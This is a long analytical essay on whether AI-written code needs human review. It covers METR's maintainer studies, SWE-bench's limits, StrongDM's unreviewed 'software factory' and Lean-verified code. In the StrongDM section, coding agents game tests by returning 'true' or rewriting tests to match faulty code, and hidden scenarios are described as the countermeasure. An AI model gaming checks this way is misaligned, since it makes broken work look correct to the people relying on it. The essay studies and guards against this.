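If people can't read all the code, companies have to decide how else to keep them informed about their software. Houck debated this on a panel with Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, and both then wrote about their positions. Houck argues that full automation would discard the knowledge people share through review.

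Houck wants to protect review by improving it, with teams keeping changes small, explaining them well, giving reviewers enough time and letting AI handle routine checks so that people can concentrate on judgement. Houck thinks teams caused much of the current overload themselves, because many never adopted these habits, most of which research had supported before AI arrived. Houck also approves of RADAR's selective approach, so the dispute isn't over whether a person must read every line.

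In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) argues that teams should share what they know early instead of waiting until the work is done. Colleagues can then suggest a better design before anyone builds the first one. Laycock also argues that junior engineers learn more by working alongside experienced ones who explain their reasoning than by reading finished code. The article recommends designing together at a whiteboard and programming in pairs, with automated checks to enforce important architectural decisions. People would review finished code only when a change crosses a security boundary, could do widespread damage, alters the architecture, touches an unfamiliar part of a critical system or leaves the team unsure.

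They agree that cognitive debt is a real danger. Laycock doubts that compulsory pull requests do much to prevent it, and some evidence supports this doubt. Most of the LeadDev respondents work where people still review AI-written code, yet few are very confident that they understand it as well as human-written code. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 62% said that reviews had come to feel less like opportunities for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a go-between because developers passed review comments straight to their agents. A company can keep requiring reviews and still lose much of the teaching that Houck wants to preserve.

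Chen and Stratton's finding that most reviewers already know the code suggests that review does more to keep knowledgeable people up to date than to teach newcomers. Keeping them up to date is still valuable, so there is also some support for Houck's claim that automation would remove something useful. Respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues were about evenly split on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). An interviewee who called review their main way of knowing what was happening in the product was reluctant to let an agent take it over.

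There is less evidence for Laycock's alternative. None of these studies compared teams that design and program together with teams that rely on review, and pairing was not among the remedies in the survey. Respondents said that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change. Some interviewees explained that an agent can build a prototype so quickly that teams discuss the design and the code in the same review. Laycock would presumably see this as a reason to bring joint design back. But it also means that a company that wanted to cut back on review today might first have to establish earlier design discussions.

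Pairing also takes two people's time, and an agent can make many decisions that no one considered in a design session. Someone has to read the code or question the agent closely to find out what those decisions were.

Review by exception also depends on recognising the exceptions. Meta uses a risk model to identify them, and Anthropic also directs human approval towards riskier changes, whereas Laycock leaves more to the team's judgement. The request for a retry loop would hardly have justified a whiteboard session, and a team that saw nothing unusual in it would have had no reason to feel unsure. A fixed rule would work better here than relying on the team to feel unsure. Gill suggests sending changes to payment logic to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who or what wrote them.

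## Passing tests compared with a maintainer's approval: METR's experiments

A company that merges changes nobody has read assumes that a responsible person would have accepted a change that passes the automated checks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested this assumption twice by checking whether maintainers would accept changes that passed the tests. In the larger study, METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected more than half of the AI-written changes that had passed, and about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once merged.

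### How SWE-bench decides that a problem is solved

*SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 resolved issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects into a benchmark for AI systems. The system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests taken from the project. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which shows that the patch hasn't broken existing features. The system never sees the tests, much as StrongDM keeps its test scenarios from its coding agents. A patch that passes all the tests counts as a solution without anyone reading it.

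The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests checked for something the issue didn't mention. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

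### Eighteen tasks in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tried to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers in METR's randomised trial, even though models were doing well on benchmarks. METR took 18 issues from that trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues, and METR scored its work with the human developers' tests.

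The agent passed all the tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors or similar faults, and two had other weaknesses in the code. In one, the main function was still wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time it took to do the average task from scratch.

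One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's version passed 26 thorough tests. But it counted the characters with new code, although the library already had a function for that, and it added unnecessary checks on its inputs. The agent's version would give users the right text but leave the maintainers with two pieces of code for the same job.

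The sample of four test-passing pull requests is very small, and the people who judged them did not maintain the projects. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software.

### Four maintainers and 95 problems

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

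The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub and didn't know whether a person or a model had written them, though they may sometimes have guessed. Continuous integration would not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook any missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. This made the review more lenient about tests, where all four test-passing pull requests had fallen short in 2025.

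Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score and divides each model's result by it, so a model whose patches would be merged for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%.

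Before this correction, the share of problems solved was on average 34.9 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. The correction reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. Maintainers would therefore have accepted roughly four in ten of the test-passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human-written ones. METR concludes that about half of the test-passing patches would not be merged even after the correction, though these averages imply a slightly lower share, around four in ten.

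The correction is rough. With only 47 human-written patches, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may have recognised an old patch and approved it, while others may have applied standards that the project adopted later. But strictness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and human-written patches averaged 90%. When it counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half of what the tests suggested.

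The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that gap may reflect the reviewer as much as the code.

### Which rejections better tests could have prevented

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. How often they gave each reason varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many problems that would previously have caused a failed test led to a complaint about quality instead, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality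 than the Claude models.

Tests can catch wrong behaviour and damage to other code, if somebody writes the right ones. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimated how many such faults the benchmark misses. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original human fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests on patches from three coding agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Any company that runs its full test suite would have caught these without human review.

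Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write tests that would show a difference between an agent's patch and the human fix. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, because an issue can often be resolved in several ways. They inspected 77 of these patches and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics program that rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the program also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, a mistake that one more test exposes.

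Overall, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the test-passing patches were incorrect, far below the share that METR's maintainers rejected. The two studies used different agents and patches, and Wang and colleagues counted only clear errors, but the difference suggests that most rejections had a cause other than demonstrably wrong behaviour.

Some of the remaining objections can also become tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor to the Python library Pydantic who added a feature by changing a format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer asked for an optional setting instead. A test of the new feature would pass with either design, but a second test could check that the old format still works. The researchers built 303 repair tasks around such requirements, all derived from real review comments, and told the agents each requirement in words.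 In results from September 2026, four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the reviewer's requirement.

He and colleagues left out comments that were too vague to test and those about naming, formatting and documentation. Formatting tools can enforce some of these conventions automatically. But each new test exists only because a reviewer read a change and objected to it.

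Other objections concern problems that no test of the program's behaviour would catch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. The warnings look the same on screen, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will move. The task's criteria treat this as a reason to reject the patch. A person has to think about how the code might change to see the problem, but an AI grader can look for it once somebody has written it down.

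### Errors in the tests and in the maintainers' decisions

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct patch would fail unless its author chose the same name by chance. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and in a small check it found an exception for only one issue in 27. If exceptions are more common, the overall gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' approval rate is smaller than METR's figures suggest, but the share of test-passing patches that maintainers rejected stays the same.

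A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. In 14, additional tests uncovered a change in behaviour that the description didn't mention. Most of the tests merged with these changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the change had any effect. METR's comparison therefore measures how often tests agree with maintainers, who also miss faults, as the experiments on reviewers showed.

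### Feedback, style and newer models

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment on it. An agent told to use the library's existing function would probably do so at once, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. This is a good reason not to read the results as a contest between people and AI, but it is weaker evidence that passing tests is enough, because someone has to notice what is wrong before the agent can correct it. An AI reviewer might do that, but METR didn't test one.

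Some of the complaints concern style, which may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. METR considered this possibility in 2025 and thought it somewhat unlikely, since documentation and clean code become more useful as a project grows. Objections to spacing or line length are weak evidence about whether code needs human readers, because a formatting tool can fix both. The split warning could matter even if agents do the maintenance, because an agent that later changed the function could overlook the stray lines as easily as a person could.

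METR's study also includes no model newer than September 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied (2026), but that score doesn't measure how many of its patches a maintainer would accept. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, partly because leading models could recite some of the original human fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

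METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance. Among the best models of their time, however, the difference in pace was small and could easily have been due to chance. METR's data therefore can't show whether the gap has since grown or closed.

Cognition's FrontierCode comes closer to an answer for the models of late 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build the first version, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They wrote the criteria a patch must meet to be mergeable, which tests and AI graders apply. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6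 Astra scored 42.8%. On the previous version, 1.1, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

Since an acceptable patch can earn less than full points, the share of acceptable patches is at least as high as these scores. The scores still can't be compared with METR's 68% for human-written patches, because no maintainer read the individual patches and the standard is probably higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions. Some of those human-written changes might therefore score zero too.

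Many of the new criteria cover requirements that the request doesn't state. If a request is about a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. For the shop, "never charge an order twice" is one such requirement. FrontierCode can check for these requirements because a maintainer spent a working week on each task deciding what they were. A company that merges changes without reading them would need someone, or something, to do that work for its own software.

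## StrongDM: software shipped without human review

StrongDM sells access management software, which controls who can get into a company's servers, databases and other systems. In July 2025 it formed a team of three to build software whose code no person would write or read. The team relied mostly on simulated customers and an AI judge to decide when a program was good enough.

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, traces the idea to late 2024, when Anthropic released a revised version of Claude 3.5. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, had noticed that with earlier models, mistakes piled up over a long task until the program collapsed. With the new model, working longer tended to make the program more correct. McCarthy founded the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, and in its first hour they wrote a charter that ruled out writing code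 by hand. The team's two rules are "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". At the start, the approach was only a hunch they wanted to test.

*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces, Willison added that StrongDM's AI lab followed these rules but the company did not yet build its main product this way.

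### Why ordinary tests failed

The agents did not get far until the team gave them tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that contains only "return true". Suppose a function has to decide whether an employee may open a file, and the test tries it with an employee who has permission. A function that always returns true will pass the test, but it will also let everyone else open the file. This is test gaming, which means producing code that passes a check without doing what the check was meant to verify.

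A second test, with an employee who lacks permission, would catch that shortcut. But tests are usually stored in the codebase, where the agent that has to pass them can also edit them. McCarthy points out that an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code as easily as it can write code that passes trivially. Adding more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

In response, the team wrote scenarios, which are stories that follow a user trying to complete a task from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned anything general. Willison compares using them to hiring an outside team to attack the software, which companies have long found effective but expensive.

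Developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on a holdout set gradually fit the model to those examples, even if it never trains on them. StrongDM's agents run a similar risk because they keep revising their code until it passes the hidden scenarios. If the feedback is detailed, they could end up with code that handles those scenarios and little else. A team could guard against this by reserving some scenarios for a final check or by regularly writing new ones.

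### From a request to finished software

StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that runs without human review. Together with the team's other accounts, it gives roughly the following sequence:

1. People describe what they want. The description can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. People also define the scenarios and any constraints.
2. Agents write the code and run it alongside simulated copies of the outside services it depends on.
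3. Other agents play the part of users and work through the scenarios.
4. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
5. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the code. The cycle repeats until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

The software that Willison saw managed people's permissions across several connected services, including Okta, which handles company logins, and Slack, a workplace chat program. In one possible scenario, a new employee in the finance department asks in Slack for access to a spreadsheet, a manager agrees, and the employee can then open that spreadsheet but not the payroll. Code that always returned true would fail this scenario because it would let the employee open the payroll too.

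Running such a scenario thousands of times on the real services would be impractical, because they limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy traffic as abuse. The team therefore had agents build working copies, which it calls digital twins, of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Each copy imitates the service's API, meaning the requests that other programs can send and the replies they receive. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the API's public documentation and had it write a self-contained program that behaved the same way, with a simple user interface. Taylor later said the team also aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to communicate with the real service.

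StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour. The team can then run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies, replay a run exactly, or create failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on the real service. Agents made these copies affordable to build. Engineers could always have built them, but McCarthy says they didn't even propose it because of the cost.

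### The satisfaction score

A conventional test either passes or fails, but much of the team's software contains language models, so the same request can turn out well on one run and badly on the next. The team therefore measures what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If agents ran 100 scenarios 50 times each, and the judge approved 4,950 of the 5,000 runs, satisfaction would be 99%.

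An average score suits software whose behaviour varies, but it can hide which scenarios fail and how serious the failures are. A score of 99% could mean that every scenario fails occasionally, or that 99 out of 100 always work and one never does. The average also weights every failure equally, so charging a customer twice would lower the score no more than showing a confusing message. The requirement that scenarios keep passing should expose one that always fails, though McCarthy doesn't say what score counts as a pass.

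The judge can be wrong too. If it rejects one satisfactory run in 200, it would raise about 50 false alarms in 10,000 runs with one real fault, and a person or a program would have to find the real fault among them.

### How many runs would reveal the double charge

Suppose the online shop built its checkout this way, with a simulated payment company and simulated customers placing orders. In one run in 10,000, the payment company charges the card but its reply gets lost, and the retry loop charges the card again. Each run has a 0.9999 probability of missing the fault. If the runs are independent, all *n* miss it with probability 0.9999^*n*, so at least one reveals it with probability 1 − 0.9999^*n*.

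| Independent runs | Chance that at least one shows a double charge |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | about 95% |
| 50,000 | about 99% |

A thousand test runs would miss this fault nine times out of ten. Yet if the shop takes 50,000 payments a month and replies get lost as often in reality as in testing, about five customers a month would pay twice. High volume is therefore an advantage of StrongDM's method. At 3,000 runs an hour, the shop would complete 30,000 runs in ten hours, far more orders than any human tester could place.

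However, the runs have to be independent. Replaying one scenario 30,000 times under the same conditions amounts to a single run if nothing in the software varies. The simulation has to vary the conditions that matter, such as when the connection breaks.

A simulation can also make rare events common. If the copy of the payment company had a 10% chance of losing the first reply in each run, 100 runs would be almost certain to include a double charge (1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%). A scenario that always lost the first reply would need only one run. Making lost replies more common is a more efficient way to find the fault than adding runs, but somebody has to think of simulating them.

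If the simulated service never loses a reply, no number of test runs will reveal the fault. The shop's original tests had this problem because a failed call to its simulated service never charged anyone.

It is unclear whether StrongDM's way of building copies would avoid the same mistake. Documentation describes the replies a service sends, so an agent working from it could easily build a copy whose replies always arrive. Compatibility with client libraries would help in part. Stripe's libraries can send idempotency keys, so a fully compatible copy should recognise them, but it could still deliver every reply. Comparing the copy with the live service over a good connection would show no difference. The team says it builds edge cases it has observed into its copies, and *The Principles* suggests replaying past incidents, both of which would help once somebody had seen a double charge.

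The judge would also need to be given the payment company's record of charges and the rule that one order should produce exactly one charge. The simulated customer places an order, waits a little longer than usual and sees a confirmation, so a judge given only the shop's screens would probably count that customer as satisfied.

### Whether the builder and the judge share blind spots

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem. When one person writes code and another writes its tests, their different assumptions expose mistakes. If the same kind of AI does both jobs, the code and tests are more likely to miss the same things. Varying the tests reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

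Keeping the scenarios hidden is a good defence against an agent that games its tests, but it does much less against an assumption that the builder and judge share. If both models assume that a failed call charges nobody, the judge won't look for a second charge, even though the builder never saw the scenario. Different models might make different mistakes, but using several doesn't guarantee that. The index of the team's website, StrongDM's *Factory*, lists a page about which models the team uses and in what roles.

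The people who define the scenarios are another source of independence. StrongDM says they set out what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter. Someone who had once dealt with a double charge could add the lost-reply scenario in a sentence. But like Monperrus's "specifiers", they can only ask for what they think of.

A programmer on Hacker News also argued that if the simulated service is wrong, the test results will be wrong too, so the team has only moved the problem back a step. StrongDM's comparisons with the live service partly address this concern, but they can't cover situations the team never compares, and real services change after the comparison ends. In Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a developer who builds similar copies asked how the team handles such changes. A former StrongDM customer expected constant breakage.

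The first programmer also doubted that a tester who doesn't understand the code would look for weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. *The Principles* includes adversarial use among the things a team can simulate, so agents could attack the program. Such attacks should find common weaknesses like SQL injection, but they are less likely to find one that depends on a peculiarity of the code, unless the attacking agent can also read the code.

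Some software takes too long to test this way. One commenter gave the example of a program that prepares data for training an AI model. A team can't tell whether the data was prepared correctly until it has trained and tested the model, so it can't run thousands of scenarios an hour. The method suits programs whose results a user can see quickly, which includes much of what StrongDM's team was building.

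Even where it works well, the method checks what the software does for its users but not how easy the code will be to change, a concern that led to many of the maintainers' objections in METR's study. McCarthy might reply that agents will make those changes, and that a poor design will make scenarios fail when they try.

### Legal responsibility for code that no one read

The Stanford article also considers who is liable if a subtle mistake in agent-written code causes an access system to fail. The liable party might be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product. The article argues that existing law assumes someone looked at the work.

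The customer who paid twice would naturally ask the shop for a refund, whoever or whatever wrote the code. It is less clear whether the shop can recover its losses from a software supplier, because software contracts commonly provide the product "as is" and limit the seller's liability. Stanford Law School observes that companies use nearly the same terms for AI-built products as they did when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. A buyer may therefore be no worse off in court than before, but is accepting a different risk.

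The buyer would also have trouble judging that risk. A supplier could truthfully say that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it on copies of the buyer's services, and that satisfaction exceeded the supplier's threshold. No industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score, and auditors have no established method for checking whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots. Suppliers could offer a new kind of warranty, tied to the range of scenarios or the accuracy of the simulated services. According to the article, this is unlikely soon, because insurers cannot price it and investors would see it as taking on extra liability.

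These are a commentator's arguments, and no court has tested them in a case about StrongDM's software. The article's claim that no human wrote the tests is also too strong, because people at StrongDM define the scenarios. A court could examine those people's decisions about what the software had to do, and the company's decision to release it without reading the code.

Human review wouldn't settle the matter either. It would record who approved the code, but the approver of the retry loop didn't know about the double charge. Under StrongDM's rules, though, nobody at the shop would even have tried to understand the code. The greatest worry raised in the Stanford article is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to repair it. An agent might well find the cause from a recording of the failed run, but the people in charge would have to decide whether to believe its explanation,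 with little knowledge of their own to check it against.

### What the team has published about results

McCarthy's essay and the team's descriptions of its methods give no figures for defects, incidents or satisfaction. They report how many scenarios the system can run, but this number doesn't measure how often the finished software fails. One commenter on Hacker News complained about the lack of measurement and said a count of how often agents departed from the specification would have been more useful than new names for techniques.

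The team released some of its work. CXDB, which stores the history of agents' conversations and the output of their tools, has about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect. The team published only a specification for Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the system, as three text files for readers to give to their own agents. Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the team started, so it had clearly built something substantial. But neither the demonstrations nor the released code shows how the software performed for customers over time.

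Cost is another open question. McCarthy's essay suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method much less interesting at that price. McCarthy's essay doesn't compare this spending with the cost of human code review.

According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, only a few companies, including StrongDM, have written publicly about leaving all their code unread. At PostHog, agents write about 70% of pull requests, and people still skim at least 80% of those.

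Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) gives figures from a much smaller operation that also relies on several layers of automated checks. Its two developers merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November. Hotfixes, which are urgent changes to software already in use, fell from eight in August to four in November. Seven of the August hotfixes were for defects, compared with one in November, when the other three were business changes. The developers consistently spend more on continuous integration than on AI.

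One urgent defect in a month with 931 merged changes is a good result, and hotfixes did not rise in proportion to output. But developers make hotfixes only for faults that somebody noticed and thought urgent. The two developers also chose their own checks and reported their own results, so the figures show what one careful pair achieved and can't replace StrongDM's missing data.

### After the sale to Delinea

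Delinea, another access management company, announced on 15 January 2026 that it had agreed to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026), before McCarthy's essay appeared on 6 February. The sale closed on 5 March, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Willison had heard that the purchase was about StrongDM's main business and unrelated to the AI lab, so it is not evidence that Delinea had examined and approved the team's method.

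The main product has continued, and Delinea's *StrongDM* tells existing customers that their installations, logins and support work as before. It is less clear what happened to the three-person team or whether anyone at Delinea still follows its two rules.

Two weeks after the sale closed, Delinea announced a product that puts a person back into the process at a different point. Yubico (2026), which makes hardware keys for secure logins, described a joint system for companies that run software factories. When an agent reaches a step with serious consequences, such as releasing software to customers, it must wait until a particular person approves the step with a hardware key. A related product, StrongDM ID, links each agent to a human sponsor. The companies planned to offer the joint system to early customers from the second quarter of 2026.

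This partly answers the question of responsibility, because a company could prove who authorised a release. But that person need not have read the code or be able to explain it.

Delinea has also begun using AI to check its code for security flaws. Lagonsin (2026), in *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security*, reported in September that the company would use Claude Mythos 5.1 on internal software that stores and manages privileged passwords and other credentials. It isn't clear whether any of that software came from StrongDM's AI team. The team's rules would have allowed AI review, since they forbid only human review.

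## Proof in place of reading: software verified in Lean

A simulated customer tests one case at a time, so even thousands of runs can miss a rare fault. A mathematical proof can cover every case. Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language Lean, argues that AI is making such proofs practical for ordinary software. People would state exactly what a program must do, and a computer would check a proof that the program does it, so nobody would have to read the code or the proof.

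### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. A unit test checks particular values, such as f(3) = 5, whereas a specification describes the right behaviour for all valid inputs (*AlgoVeri*, 2026).

*Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses a list. A test might check that it turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. A theorem could state that, for any two lists, joining them and then reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. This theorem covers infinitely many lists, but it doesn't fully describe reversal, because a function that always returns an empty list also satisfies it.

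In Lean, the program and the theorem are written in the same language. A person or an AI builds the proof from commands called tactics, which break the theorem into simpler statements until nothing remains to prove. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so it doesn't matter who found the proof or how clumsy it is. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) observes that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters.

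Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. In July 2026, ImperialViolet wrote a decoder for the Zstandard compression format in Lean and asked AI models to prove demanding properties of one part of it. Several models could do so in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the code to make it easier to reason about, and the decoder ran ten times slower than the standard one. Still, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this kind of saving in labour to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

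### The conversion of zlib

The best-known example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, a compression library in C that countless programs use. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, ran the experiment in early 2026 with Claude, which had no special training for proving theorems. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

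1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about the code's most important properties.
4. Work began on a faster version, along with a proof that it behaves the same as the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote in February.

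Pant reports that the conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. Senjak (2018) had already written a DEFLATE compressor in another proof assistant, Coq, and proved that decompression reverses it, but the newer proof required much less human work.

The central theorem of lean-zip is short. For every sequence of bytes *d* smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level *k*,

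decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = ok *d*

where "ok" means that decompression succeeds without an error. Whatever data a user compresses, within the size limit, decompression returns the same data.

De Moura attributes the size limit to Claude's use of a cap on the number of steps in the proof, and expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. Slides from Lean (2026) show that by June the theorem let the caller choose a maximum size instead. The original limit is harmless for most uses, but a summary can easily omit it, as in the description "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." from De Moura's March talk, *Lean* (2026).

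### Programs that satisfy the theorem without compressing anything

Suppose "compress" and "decompress" both return their input unchanged. Then decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = decompress(*d*) = ok *d*, so the theorem holds, but no file gets smaller. zlib has a similar setting, level 0, which stores data without compressing it.

No compressor that satisfies the round-trip theorem could also meet a requirement that its output always be shorter than its input. There are 2^*n* different sequences of *n* bits, but only 2^*n* − 1 shorter sequences, counting the empty one. If a compressor shortened every sequence of *n* bits, at least two of them would have the same compressed form, and the decompressor could recover only one. A useful compressor shortens the files people actually have, which is established by measuring it on such files.

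The theorem would also hold for a compressor whose files only its own decompressor can read. The project proved other results too, including separate round trips for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format. Its proofs also cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and a checksum that detects damaged data. But the round-trip proofs cover decompression only of files that the library itself compressed. De Moura's main evidence that the library is compatible with files from other software is that it passes zlib's test suite. This is good evidence, but the tests cover only chosen inputs, so de Moura goes too far in writing that passing them confirms the two versions behave the same.

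Users also need to check that the proof covers the functions they call. The project's own documentation, *lean-zip* (kim-em, March 2026), describes the package as Lean bindings for zlib, meaning code that lets Lean programs use the C library. Its examples call Zlib.compress, but the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress. A programmer who installed the package for its proof and copied the example could well run the unverified C code.

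### Faults found by testing the verified program

In April 2026, the researcher kirancodes tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing it, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how kirancodes first removed the theorems, documentation and C bindings, so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but it found two faults.

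One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its contents, and the parser used this number without checking it against the size of the file. The header of a 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The project had no theorems about the archive parser.

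The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. When a computer holds this total in 64 bits, it wraps around to zero at 2^64, so a file header that gave the size as 2^64 − 1 produced a total of 23 instead of 2^64 + 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

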